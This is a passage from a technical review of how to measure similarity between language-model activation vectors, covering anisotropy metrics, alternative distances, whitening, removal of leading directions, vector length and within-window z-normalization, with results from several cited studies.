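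| Model | Mean cosine | Top dimension's share | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% | 0.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | 8.4% | 3.0% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% | 0.2% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.415 | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| all-MiniLM-L12 | 0.019 | 0.4% | 39.4% |

E5-large looks more anisotropic than Qwen2.5-7B by mean cosine, but its variance is spread far more evenly. RoBERTa and SFR-Embedding-Mistral have almost the same participation ratio, although RoBERTa's largest dimension has about 17 times the share of SFR-Embedding-Mistral's. It is therefore worth reporting at least the mean cosine, the top component's share and the participation ratio.

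IsoScore, another common measure, reduces to (PR − 1)/(d − 1), the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it adds little to this list.

### Measures that limit large differences

Parupudi's comparison of 19 similarity measures is the most systematic evidence on when cosine performs poorly. It covers models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. Ten were trained to produce embeddings for comparison by cosine, and nine were plain language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. Each measure's score is the rank correlation between its similarities and the human labels.

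Parupudi called the nine models with a dominant dimension anisotropic. Cosine had an average score of 0.324 in these models and 0.602 in the other ten. Recall that the best alternative gained 0.055 in the first group and almost nothing in the second. The table shows the average gain or loss of eight measures compared with cosine:

| Measure | How it compares two vectors | Anisotropic models | Other models |
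|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based | Correlates the ranks of the entries | +0.053 | 0.000 |
| Canberra | Adds up \|x − y\| / (\|x\| + \|y\|) | +0.051 | −0.004 |
| Bray–Curtis | Rescales the Manhattan distance | +0.039 | −0.001 |
| Fractional, p = 0.5 | Adds up the roots of the differences | +0.034 | −0.001 |
| Manhattan (L1) | Adds up the differences | +0.028 | −0.001 |
| Euclidean (L2) | Adds up the squared differences | −0.006 | 0.000 |
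| Chebyshev | Keeps only the largest difference | −0.115 | −0.042 |
| Dot product | Adds up the products of the entries | −0.152 | −0.019 |

In the anisotropic models, performance falls as large differences get more weight, from the fractional distance through Manhattan and Euclidean to Chebyshev, because a high-variance dimension then contributes more of the total distance. If one dimension has a standard deviation of 30 and the other 767 have a standard deviation of 1, the large dimension contributes 54% of the expected squared Euclidean distance but only about 4% of the expected Manhattan distance.

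Parupudi also found that model size didn't explain the gain. The best alternative gained 0.067 in Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.004 in SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which has the same number of parameters. Vector length didn't explain it either, because the average gain across all models was still 0.026 after scaling every vector to length one. A model's training only roughly predicted whether it was anisotropic. E5-Mistral was anisotropic even though it was trained for cosine, while multilingual BERT, a plain language model, was not. The geometry therefore has to be measured for each model.

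These results are for sentence embeddings, in which one vector represents a whole sentence, and the texts were short and mostly English. They don't show which measure finds better matches between activation windows. Even with a gain of 0.055, the anisotropic models still perform far worse than the others.

Rank-based and L1-type measures also depend on the model's axes, so they offer less protection against a dominant direction that mixes many dimensions. In a window search, a single matrix multiplication gives all the dot products or Euclidean distances between tokens, but Manhattan distances need a separate pass over the d dimensions for every pair. Canberra distance counts noise around zero as much as a real change of sign, because the entries 0.001 and −0.001 contribute the maximum value of 1.

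### Removing leading directions

A dominant direction can also be deleted before the search, with any distance measure. The method, known as all-but-the-top, has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean μ from every token vector.
2. Find the first k principal components v₁, …, vₖ of a large sample.
3. Subtract each vector's component along them:

x′ = (x − μ) − Σ (vᵢ·(x − μ)) vᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, k.

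Unlike scaling by dimension, this gives equivalent results if someone rotates the space, since the principal components rotate with it.

Parupudi used this method to test whether dominant directions cause cosine's weakness. In the nine anisotropic models, removing one direction raised cosine's average score from 0.324 to 0.364 and cut the best alternative's advantage over cosine by 38%. Removing five directions cut the advantage by 76%, and removing ten cut it by 87% and raised cosine's score to 0.417. The changes had the same sign in all nine models.

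To check whether removing any ten directions would have the same effect, Parupudi repeated the test with ten random orthogonal directions, averaging five draws per model. This reduced the advantage only from 0.055 to 0.049. In GPT-2, removing the ten leading directions reduced the advantage from 0.148 to 0.016, while removing ten random ones raised it to 0.21. The effect is therefore specific to the leading directions. This doesn't prove that they contain only noise, because removing them also removes any useful information they carry.

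In the ten models with well-spread variance, removing ten leading directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014. The loss is small, but it suggests these directions carried information about meaning, so removing them by default would be a mistake.

For windows, the removal applies to every token, and its effect is easy to calculate. The squared distance between two centered windows splits exactly into a part along the removed directions and a part along the others:

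D² = Σₜ Σᵢ (vᵢ·(xₜ − yₜ))², with i running over all d directions.

The share that comes from the first k directions shows how much they matter for a particular pair. This share may be large for a typical pair even if it isn't for the closest pairs, so it is worth computing for both.

There is no published result on how many directions to remove for a window search. One approach is to plot the eigenvalues, look for a gap after the first few, and then read the tokens with the highest and lowest values along each leading direction. If a direction mostly separates early positions from late ones, or code from prose, it may be safe to remove when the search should ignore that difference. If a direction separates tokens by what the model is about to do, removing it could erase the motifs.

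### Whitening and Mahalanobis distance

Whitening keeps all the directions but gives them the same variance. Write the covariance matrix as C = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal components and Λ is a diagonal matrix of their variances. For now, assume that all the variances are positive. The two usual versions are:

- **PCA whitening:** z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ)
- **ZCA whitening:** z = U Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ)

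PCA whitening expresses the vector in principal components and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. ZCA whitening does the same and then rotates the result back towards the original axes. If W is the matrix that multiplies x − μ, the new covariance is WCWᵀ. For the PCA version this is

Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (UΛUᵀ) U Λ^(−1/2) = Λ^(−1/2) Λ Λ^(−1/2) = I,

the identity matrix, which means variance one in every direction and no correlations. The extra rotation in the ZCA version doesn't change this.

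The Euclidean distance between two whitened vectors z and z′ follows in one line, because the mean cancels and WᵀW = UΛ⁻¹Uᵀ = C⁻¹ for both versions:

‖z − z′‖² = (x − y)ᵀ WᵀW (x − y) = (x − y)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − y).

The right-hand side is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures a difference relative to how much the data usually vary in that direction. If the same transformation is applied at every token, the squared distance between two windows is the sum of this expression over the m tokens.

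Whitening differs from standardization when dimensions are correlated. Suppose two dimensions each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so the variance is 1.9 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1). The differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a squared length of 2, and standardization leaves them unchanged. After whitening, their squared lengths are 2/1.9 ≈ 1.05 and 2/0.1 = 20. The second now counts 19 times as much as the first because the two dimensions rarely move in opposite directions.

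PCA and ZCA whitening differ only by a rotation, so raw Euclidean and cosine searches give the same results with either. The choice matters for Manhattan distance, ranks and within-window z-normalization. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, chose ZCA because, of all whitening transformations, it changes the original vectors least on average. ZCA also makes the columns easier to interpret, since they stay as close as possible to the model's dimensions.

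### Small directions, ridge terms and truncation

Whitening amplifies low-variance directions, much as corpus standardization amplifies low-variance dimensions. The covariance matrix alone doesn't show whether a low-variance direction holds subtle information or mostly noise.

Two modifications limit this problem. A ridge term adds a small constant ε to every variance before the division. Truncation keeps only the first k whitened components and drops the rest. All the treatments so far then have the same form,

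D² = Σₜ Σᵢ w(λᵢ) (vᵢ·(xₜ − yₜ))²,

and differ only in the weight w that they give to a direction with variance λ. The table applies them to 768 directions whose variances fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The ridge constant equals the variance of the 50th direction, and truncation keeps 50 directions. The last two columns give each group's share of the expected squared distance.

| Treatment | Weight w(λ) | Top 10 directions | Lowest 384 directions |
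|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 94% | 0.08% |
| Removal of the top 10 | 0 for the top 10, 1 for the rest | 0% | 1.4% |
| Whitening | 1/λ | 1.3% | 50% |
| Whitening with a ridge | 1/(λ + ε) | 13% | 4.3% |
| Truncated whitening | 1/λ for the top 50, 0 for the rest | 20% | 0% |

Under plain whitening, half of the distance comes from directions that together hold less than a thousandth of the variance. Adding the ridge term whitens directions with variances far above ε almost fully and leaves those far below it with a small influence. Truncation discards the low-variance directions, so it is the opposite of removing the leading ones.

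Ono and colleagues use a ridge term of ε = 0.001. The effect of a fixed value varies by model and layer, because activation variance differs greatly between them. It is safer to choose ε relative to the eigenvalues, for example as a fraction of their average, and to repeat the search with a few other values.

Whitening also makes the distances between random tokens more uniform. It raises the participation ratio to d, so by the formula above, the squared distances vary by about 5% of their mean with 768 dimensions and 2% with 4,096. The variation is usually smaller still for windows of several tokens. A pair at 80% of the typical distance can therefore be unusually close after whitening, even if such pairs were common before.

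### When the sample is too small

Whitening fails completely if a researcher estimates the covariance from too few points and then compares those same points. Take n points in d dimensions, with n no greater than d + 1, and suppose that they are affinely independent. This means that no point lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through any of the others, which usually holds for distinct activation vectors. After whitening, every pair lies at the same squared distance, 2(n − 1). None of the studies cited here states this result, but it has a short derivation:

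1. Put the centered points into the rows of an n × d matrix X. Its rank is n − 1.
2. The sample covariance is C = XᵀX/(n − 1). It may have no inverse, so use the pseudoinverse C⁺, which inverts the positive variances and ignores directions without variance.
3. The dot products between the whitened points are the entries of XC⁺Xᵀ = (n − 1) X(XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ = (n − 1)P, where P is the projection onto the space spanned by the columns of X.
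4. Centering makes every column of X sum to zero. The columns span an (n − 1)-dimensional space, so they span all lists of n numbers that sum to zero. The projection onto that space has 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n everywhere else.
5. The squared distance between any two points is therefore (n − 1)[2(1 − 1/n) + 2/n] = 2(n − 1).

Whitening three points in a plane turns any triangle into an equilateral one with sides of length 2, even if two corners were almost touching and the third was far away. Using cosine doesn't help, because every pair has a cosine of −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of points.

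A motif search on such data would still return a nearest neighbor for every window, but rounding errors would determine which one. Exact copies would still be at distance zero, because identical points aren't affinely independent. The search could therefore find verbatim repetitions but miss near-copies, so it might wrongly appear to work.

In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) train language models to produce text whose internal features resemble those of a reference text. They whiten the features with a matrix estimated from a few generated samples. This low-rank estimate caused a related problem by systematically shrinking the whitened reference vector, which weakened the training signal. They corrected for it by scaling the vectors to length one when comparing samples with the reference. Even with this imperfect estimate, removing whitening was among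 the changes that hurt their method most.

Their matrix doesn't subtract the mean, but nearly the same algebra applies. If the samples are linearly independent, whitening places them all at right angles to each other, regardless of their content.

Having more than d + 1 points prevents exact equality but doesn't guarantee a good estimate. For independent, normally distributed data with variance 1 in every direction, the Marchenko–Pastur law describes the spread of the estimated variances. They range from about 0.47 to 1.73 with 10 samples per dimension, and from 0.81 to 1.21 with 100. Whitening would rescale the data to remove this spread, even though it is only sampling error. A reasonable minimum is 100 tokens per dimension, or about 410,000 tokens for a model with 4,096 dimensions, and it is better to use more because neighboring tokens are correlated.

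These numbers make whitening whole windows impractical in most cases. A flattened window of 16 tokens with 4,096 dimensions has 65,536 coordinates, so its covariance matrix has 4.3 billion entries and takes 34 gigabytes in double precision. A text of 50,000 tokens has only 49,985 such windows. If none of them is an exact linear combination of the others, whitening them with their own covariance matrix makes them all equally far apart. Collecting a hundred non-overlapping windows per coordinate would require about 105 million tokens.

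Whitening therefore belongs at the token level, where the covariance matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries and takes 134 megabytes. The same transformation then applies to every token in every window. It doesn't remove correlations between successive tokens, so a shared topic can still make two windows close at all 16 tokens.

### Results that changed after correction

Several studies from 2026 show that correcting for anisotropy can change a conclusion. The closest to a motif search is *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, in which Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also look for nearest neighbors. They wanted to select useful training examples for a 16-billion-parameter model from a pool of 2 million. For each test question, they picked the examples with the most similar last-layer vectors by cosine, using either the raw vectors or vectors transformed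 by truncated PCA whitening.

| Training data | Average score on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All 2 million examples | 83.25 |
| 70,000 random examples | 82.58 |
| 70,000 by ordinary cosine | 82.60 |
| 70,000 by cosine after whitening | 83.96 |

Each score is the average of five runs. Selecting examples by ordinary cosine did no better than chance, while selecting them after whitening beat training on the full pool. The pattern was similar with 100,000 examples (82.28 by ordinary cosine and 83.86 after whitening). These results are good evidence that whitening found more useful neighbors, but they don't separate the effect of equalizing the variances from the effect of dropping the smallest directions.

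Ono and colleagues studied tests for social bias in word vectors. These tests compare cosines to check, for example, whether the names of one ethnic group lie closer to pleasant words than the names of another. Whitening changed whether the result was statistically significant in 22 of 70 combinations of model and test. Twelve results lost significance and ten gained it. In GPT-2, the effect size for associating musical instruments with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones was −0.87 before whitening, which has the wrong sign, and 1.05 afterwards, which has the expected sign.

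There is no correct answer for how biased a model should appear, so the changes alone don't show that whitening helped. For that, Ono and colleagues compared cosines with human ratings of similarity. They measured agreement by rank correlation:

| Model | Mean cosine before whitening | Word pairs, before → after | Sentence pairs, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.428 → 0.596 |
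| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| BERT trained for sentence similarity | 0.386 | 0.718 → 0.734 | 0.840 → 0.786 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.707 → 0.684 |

The word pairs come from the WordSim-353 dataset and the sentence pairs from STS-B. Whitening helped GPT-2 greatly but lowered the sentence scores of the other four models in the table, although the drop for RoBERTa was not statistically significant. After whitening, the mean cosine was 0.013 for word2vec and at most 0.002 for the other four models, so a mean cosine near zero did not guarantee better similarities. The mean cosine before whitening also didn't reliably predict how many bias results would change. It was much higher for RoBERTa than for word2vec, but only one of RoBERTa's ten results changed, compared with three for word2vec.

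Earlier studies of code models found that C-family languages or Go occupy a central place in the models' representations. Diera and colleagues repeated the analysis after subtracting the mean, a simpler correction than whitening, and restricting the comparison to programs of similar length. They found groups of related languages but no universal center. Scripting languages such as Python were closest to English descriptions.

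The second control may have mattered as much as the first. In one model before matching, the rank correlation between a language's similarity to English and the average length of its programs reached 0.96 at some layers. A search with a fixed window length avoids this problem because every window contains the same number of tokens.

Whitening can also make a single cosine easier to interpret. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two directions in the activations of Qwen2.5 models, one associated with correct reasoning and one with refusing harmful requests. It used whitened cosine so that anisotropy would not create a spurious relationship. The cosine was consistently negative in the middle and later layers, with an average size of about 0.13. This is about six times the typical size for random directions in a whitened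 space of 2,048 dimensions, which is about 1/√2048 = 0.022.

### When the leading directions matter

The leading directions sometimes contain the information a researcher is looking for. *Isotropy Cliffs* (Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, 2026) recorded the residual stream at the last token of multiple-choice questions in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. IsoScore rose through the early layers and then dropped sharply at a middle or late layer. At the same point, questions with the same answer began to cluster.

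In Qwen3-8B, for example, decoding the answer directly from the stream was 33% accurate just before the drop and 96% accurate just after it. Across models, tasks and prompts, steeper drops went with higher accuracy on the questions (a rank correlation of 0.84 in absolute value). The variance had become more concentrated because the model's answer had become fixed.

Coskun and colleagues then removed the ten leading components while the models ran. They estimated the components from 4,000 questions and tested the effect on 1,000 others. Removing the components at the layer just after the drop destroyed the clusters and reduced accuracy by up to 40%, but removing them at the three preceding layers had little effect. Qwen3-8B was an exception because the clusters re-formed in later layers and accuracy fell only slightly.

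The two studies estimated the leading directions from different kinds of samples, which may be why this result seems to contradict the improvement that Parupudi found. Parupudi used embeddings of varied sentences. Coskun and colleagues used the point where a model chooses between a few answers, so the choice was probably a major source of variance. Leading directions always depend on the sample, and in a narrow sample the pattern of interest can become one of them.

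Whitening can hide clusters for the same reason, as a made-up example with 768 dimensions shows. Half of the tokens have a value near 30 along one direction and half have a value near −30. The standard deviation within each group is 1 along that direction, as it is along every other. The table gives the expected squared distances between two tokens:

| Treatment | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
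| None | 1,536 | 5,136 |
| Whitening estimated on these tokens | 1,534 | 1,538 |
| Whitening estimated on general text | 1,534 | 1,894 |

Without whitening, the groups are easy to tell apart. If the covariance is estimated from the same tokens, the direction that separates the groups has a variance of 901. Whitening shrinks this direction until the groups differ by only 4 in squared distance, far less than the random variation between pairs. A ridge term doesn't prevent this, because it only limits how much whitening enlarges low-variance directions.

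The last row assumes that only 1% of the tokens in a large general sample come from these two groups and that the rest vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The variance along the direction is then about 10, so whitening shrinks it much less and the groups stay distinguishable. The mean and covariance should therefore come from broad text, even when the search covers only one kind of prompt.

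## Keeping or discarding the length of the vectors

Centering, scaling and whitening determine how much each dimension or direction counts in a distance, but not whether a difference in length should count when two tokens' vectors point the same way. Mean token cosine ignores that difference, while raw Euclidean distance includes it and also favors short vectors, which is easy to overlook.

Suppose a query vector has length 100. One candidate also has length 100 and a cosine of 0.6 with the query, while another has length 50 and a cosine of 0.5. Their Euclidean distances to the query are 89.4 and 86.6, so the shorter vector is closer even though its direction matches less well. For a positive cosine c, the distance is smallest when the candidate is c times as long as the query. (This and the other calculations in this section that name no source are derivations.)

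### What the next layer receives

The main reason to discard length is that the layers of a pre-LN model receive only normalized vectors. McClendon and colleagues therefore describe the computation as depending far more on a vector's direction than on its scale. These models also normalize the final vector before scoring the possible next tokens, so its length can't affect the prediction directly.

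Length has an indirect effect, which *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out. A layer takes a normalized copy of the vector as input but adds its update to the original. An update of length 10 at right angles to the vector turns it by 27° if the vector has length 20, but by only 3° if it has length 200. Two windows whose vectors have the same directions but different lengths therefore give the next layer the same input, but their vectors can point in different directions after the update.

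### Growth across layers

The second common reason to drop length is that vectors get longer with depth. An early measurement from 2023 put the growth in GPT-2 XL at about 4.5% per layer through most of the model, which amounts to a factor of about 3.7 over 30 layers. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, measured three models:

| Model | Growth per layer | Growth over the layers studied |
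|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11.1% | 4.3-fold |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.7% | 1.5-fold |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.6% | 4.4-fold |

These growth rates vary through a model. In GPT-2 small, 12 layers of 11.1% growth would lengthen the vectors by a factor of only 3.5, but *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that the increase from the input embeddings to the final layers often reaches several orders of magnitude. A single growth rate won't correct for these differences in length, so a researcher has to measure the lengths at each layer.

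This growth doesn't change the ranking in a search within one layer, because multiplying all the vectors by the same factor multiplies every distance by that factor. Length affects the ranking only through differences between tokens in that layer. In a comparison between layers, growth can outweigh differences in direction. Suppose the vectors have length 100 at layer 10 and grow by 4.5% per layer. A token whose direction never changes has a vector of length 375 at layer 40, which is 275 away from its own vector at layer 10. Two tokens with orthogonal vectors at layer 10 are only 141 apart.

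The usual remedy is to center and scale each layer separately:

x′ = (x − μ(ℓ)) / s(ℓ),

where μ(ℓ) is the mean vector at layer ℓ and s(ℓ) is the root mean square length of the centered vectors, both from a large sample. This puts the layers on a common scale but preserves the differences in length between tokens. Corpus standardization also works if each layer has its own means and standard deviations.

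Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) had to deal with this growth in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, where they trained a single sparse autoencoder on all the layers of a model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes each activation vector by a small number of active features. They standardized the vectors and measured the reconstruction error relative to the variance so that layers with long vectors wouldn't dominate training. Before computing cosines between adjacent layers, they subtracted each layer's mean, which removes the component that all vectors at that layer share. They describe the subtraction as a control for changes in length, but cosine already ignores changes of scale.

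Scaling doesn't solve two other problems with comparing layers. First, a token's vectors at adjacent layers resemble each other because the residual stream is a running sum. Lawson and colleagues found a stronger resemblance in larger Pythia models. A search over several layers should therefore exclude matches between a window and the same tokens at nearby layers, just as it excludes overlapping windows. Second, layers may represent the same information along different directions. Lawson and colleagues tested this by mapping each layer into the final layer's coordinates with a learned linear transformation, and their main findings changed little.

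### Evidence that length carries information

A vector's length may reflect what a model is doing at a token. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared answers that Qwen3 models gave with and without written reasoning. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, the vectors were consistently longer when the model reasoned. In the later layers, words that structure an argument, such as "if" and "but", tended to have long vectors.

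Zhang and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders and picked out the features that were most active during reasoning. In four Qwen3 and Llama models, the rank correlation between vector length and the activity of these features was 0.84 to 0.88. However, they computed the correlation across all layers, and both quantities rise with depth, so the shared rise could produce much of it. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether length distinguishes between tokens at a single layer, which is what matters for a search within that layer.

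In a further experiment, shrinking unusually long vectors to a tenth of their length in the last quarter of the layers made Qwen3-14B do far worse on reasoning tasks. Shrinking the vectors of the same share of random tokens did much less damage, so the tokens with long vectors are evidently important. But shrinking a vector also makes every later update ten times as large relative to it, so the experiment doesn't show that small differences in length between two windows reflect different computations.

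### Movement between tokens in reasoning models

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, compared Euclidean and cosine measures directly on sequences of activations. Their score, StALT, summarizes how far the activations move while a model writes an answer. With h(t, ℓ) for the vector at token t after layer ℓ, its calculation has four steps:

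1. Measure the movement from the previous token at each layer: A(t, ℓ) = ‖h(t, ℓ) − h(t − 1, ℓ)‖.
2. Measure the movement from the previous layer at each token: B(t, ℓ) = ‖h(t, ℓ) − h(t, ℓ − 1)‖.
3. At each token, average A over the layers, with weights proportional to exp(B(t, ℓ)/τ). The constant τ is normally 1.
4. Average the result over the tokens.

They tested whether correct answers score higher than incorrect ones. The five reasoning models were three sizes of Qwen3, SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b, and the two comparison models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) and MMLU-Pro, which they divided into science and technology subjects and other subjects. The results are AUROC values, which give the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a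 random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.

To test the role of vector length, they replaced the Euclidean distance in A or B with cosine similarity and averaged the similarities without layer weights. The table shows the results for movement between tokens on GSM8K. The last column is a recalculation, explained below.

| Model | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity, as published | Cosine with the sign reversed |
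|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

In the published results, Euclidean distance performs much better than cosine on Qwen3, while cosine performs better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Furuya and Tanimura conclude that in reasoning models, the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement and not in its direction alone.

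However, a larger movement gives a higher distance but a lower cosine similarity. If correct answers involve more movement, their cosine similarity should be lower, and its AUROC should fall below 0.5. Reversing the sign of a score turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, and doing this for cosine similarity gives AUROCs almost equal to those for Euclidean distance. Averaged over the three Qwen3 models and all five sets of questions, the AUROC is 0.70 for Euclidean distance, 0.33 for cosine similarity as published, and 0.67 for cosine similarity with the sign reversed. Reversing the sign therefore reduces the apparent gap between the two measures from 0.38 to 0.03.

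The reversal in the other two models has the same explanation. On GSM8K, their correct answers involved less movement by either measure, so the distance scored below 0.5 and the similarity above it. Reversing the sign of the distance gives 0.67 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.61 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, close to their cosine results of 0.67 and 0.65. The study is therefore weak evidence for keeping length. Even the small remaining advantage on Qwen3 may not come from changes in length between tokens, because the distance between two vectors of equal length r at an angle θ is 2r·sin(θ/2), which increases with r even if the angle stays the same.

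StALT's layer weights show how length affects comparisons between layers. On MATH-500, changing τ from almost 0 to 5 made no visible difference to any Qwen3 result, so the weights effectively selected the single layer with the largest update at each token. Updates are measured by raw distance, so late layers, where vectors are longer, probably score higher, and the selected layer may not be the one where the direction changed most. The weighting still helped on this task, since equal weights lowered the AUROC of Qwen3-1.7B from 0.78 to 0.72.

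### The argument for angles

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, argues instead for discarding length. He argues that a vector's direction represents the concept and its length how strongly the concept is present, so Euclidean distance mixes the two. He adds that angles are unaffected by the growth in vector length with depth.

His method detects harmful prompts without training on any. It records the last token's vector at one layer for 200 safe prompts and finds their first principal component c. For a new prompt with vector x, it computes the angle

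θ = arccos(x·c / ‖x‖)

and measures how unusual that angle is compared with those of the safe prompts. In six versions of two small Qwen models, the AUROC for telling harmful prompts from ordinary ones was between 0.937 and 0.964. These results show that angles can be useful, but not that they work better than Euclidean distances, for several reasons:

- **Depth:** Each comparison stays within one layer, so growth across layers can't explain an advantage for angles.
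- **Reference:** The main method measures the angle to a principal component, while the Euclidean baseline measures the distance to the mean of the safe prompts.
- **Scoring:** The main method flags angles that are unusually large or unusually small. The Euclidean baseline flags only large distances, so it misses harmful prompts that lie unusually close to the mean.

The choice of reference alone noticeably affects the AUROC. Replacing the principal component with the mean vector, while still using cosine, lowered the AUROC by 0.008 to 0.050 in four versions and raised it by 0.009 and 0.004 in the other two. In those two versions, the Euclidean baseline also came close to the main method. A test that isolates the effect of length would apply the same reference and scoring rule to both the recorded vectors and the vectors scaled to length 1.

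The harmful prompts were also unusually uniform. Their angles had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05 radians, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for ordinary prompts. Llorente-Saguer thinks this is most likely because the harmful prompts follow a narrow template, which would make them easy to detect by many measures.

### Distances after the model's own normalization

Between the raw stream and plain cosine lies a third option, which is to compare the vectors that the next layer actually receives. RMSNorm turns x into a vector z with the entries

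zₖ = gₖ √d xₖ / ‖x‖,

where gₖ is the learned weight, or gain, for dimension k. Without the gain, all these vectors have the same length, so comparing them adds nothing to a search by mean token cosine (or almost nothing, if the model uses LayerNorm).

With the gain, the squared distance between two windows becomes

D² = d Σₜ Σₖ gₖ² (xₜₖ/‖xₜ‖ − yₜₖ/‖yₜ‖)².

A dimension with a small gain counts for less in the distance, which can change the nearest neighbor. For example, the query token (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the candidates A = (0.8, 0, 0.6) and B = (0, 0.6, 0.8) all have length 1. RMS normalization without the gain scales them to length √3, and the squared distances from the query are then 2.16 for A and 3.84 for B. With gains of 0.1, 1 and 1, A stays at 2.16 but B drops to 1.94 and becomes the nearest neighbor, because the small gain shrinks its difference from the query in the first dimension.

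This is closer to what the model's layers read from the stream, but the gains are partly arbitrary. Doubling gₖ and halving all the weights that read dimension k leaves the layer's output unchanged but quadruples that dimension's contribution to D². In a model rotated for compression, the gains may already be part of the neighboring weight matrices. For the feed-forward block, one can avoid this ambiguity by multiplying z by the block's first weight matrix and comparing the results, because that distance doesn't depend on how the scaling is divided between gains and weights.

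The gains also make vector lengths unequal again. In some models they enlarge the first token's vector much more than other tokens' vectors, so sink tokens still need separate treatment. Across 16 language models, *LayerRoPE* found that both the size and the direction of the gain vector change with depth, so distances that include the gain still need a separate scale for each layer. The attention and feed-forward parts of one layer also usually have different gains.

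### Testing whether length matters

The effect of length on a particular search is easy to measure:

1. Exclude or mask massive activations, then center and scale the dimensions as planned.
2. Run the raw Euclidean search and save the ten nearest neighbors of each of several hundred windows.
3. Divide every token's vector by its length, run the search again and count how many of the ten neighbors change.
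4. As a control, multiply each unit vector by the length of a randomly chosen token from the same layer, and repeat the search.

If few neighbors change in step 3, the choice hardly matters and unit vectors are the simpler option. If many change, the texts of matches found by only one of the two searches should show what length contributes. The control, which shuffles the lengths, shows how much the neighbors change when length is unrelated to the tokens. If the real lengths make the neighbors no more relevant than the shuffled lengths do, there is little reason to keep the real lengths.

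The average share of the distance that comes from length is a poor substitute for this test. If lengths vary independently of direction, with a standard deviation of v times their mean, then length accounts for roughly

v² / (v² + 1 − c)

of the squared distance between tokens with cosine c. With v = 0.1, the share is 2% at a cosine of 0.5 but 50% at a cosine of 0.99. Length can thus be negligible for typical pairs and still decide the order of the best matches. Unit length doesn't correct everything else either: for sentence embeddings, Parupudi still found alternatives that outperformed cosine after scaling all the vectors to length 1.

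A search can also keep length as a separate quantity, for example by adding λ Σₜ (log ‖xₜ‖ − log ‖yₜ‖)² to the squared distance between the unit vectors, where λ sets how much length counts. The logarithm turns growth by a constant factor into a constant offset, which is easy to subtract at each layer. Dhor and Chen similarly added log length as a variable to a linear model of how the stream changes with depth, and the fitted model's growth rates came within 3% of the measured ones. No published study seems to have used a separate length term for window matching, so a researcher would have to choose λ by testing it on matches they already trust.

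## Normalizing each dimension within the window

Within-window z-normalization discards much more than vector length. In each dimension, it keeps only the shape, meaning the order and relative size of the rises and falls. Most matrix-profile programs do this by default, so a researcher who runs one on activations needs to know what the step assumes. (The calculations in this section that name no source are derivations.)

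### Why time-series programs z-normalize

When a patient moves during a heart recording, the signal drifts up or down, so the same heartbeat appears at different levels. *Linear-Trend Normalization for Multivariate Subsequence Similarity Search* (Germain, Truong and Oudre, 2024) gives two reasons why z-normalization is the most popular choice for motif discovery. It ignores differences in level and scale, and programs can compute it quickly from running sums. The second reason matters little for activations, because programs can also update raw and cosine distances between windows quickly.

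The same paper provides evidence for the first reason by testing how well different distances recover all occurrences of each repeated pattern in a recording. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of reported occurrences that are real with the share of real occurrences found. The last column is for a variant that also removes linear trends.

| Data | Dimensions | Raw Euclidean | z-normalized | Trend removed |
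|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, one pattern | 5 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Synthetic, five patterns | 5 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Heartbeats, healthy patients | 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Heartbeats, mixed patients | 2 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Pulse and heart signals while running | 7 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Arm movements | 27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Raw distance was bound to do much worse than z-normalized distance on the synthetic data, because those series consist of patterns placed on top of a random walk, which makes their level irrelevant. On the last two datasets, the two distances did about equally well. Z-normalization therefore helps when changes of level obscure the patterns being compared, and whether it helps with activations depends on whether changes of level do the same there.

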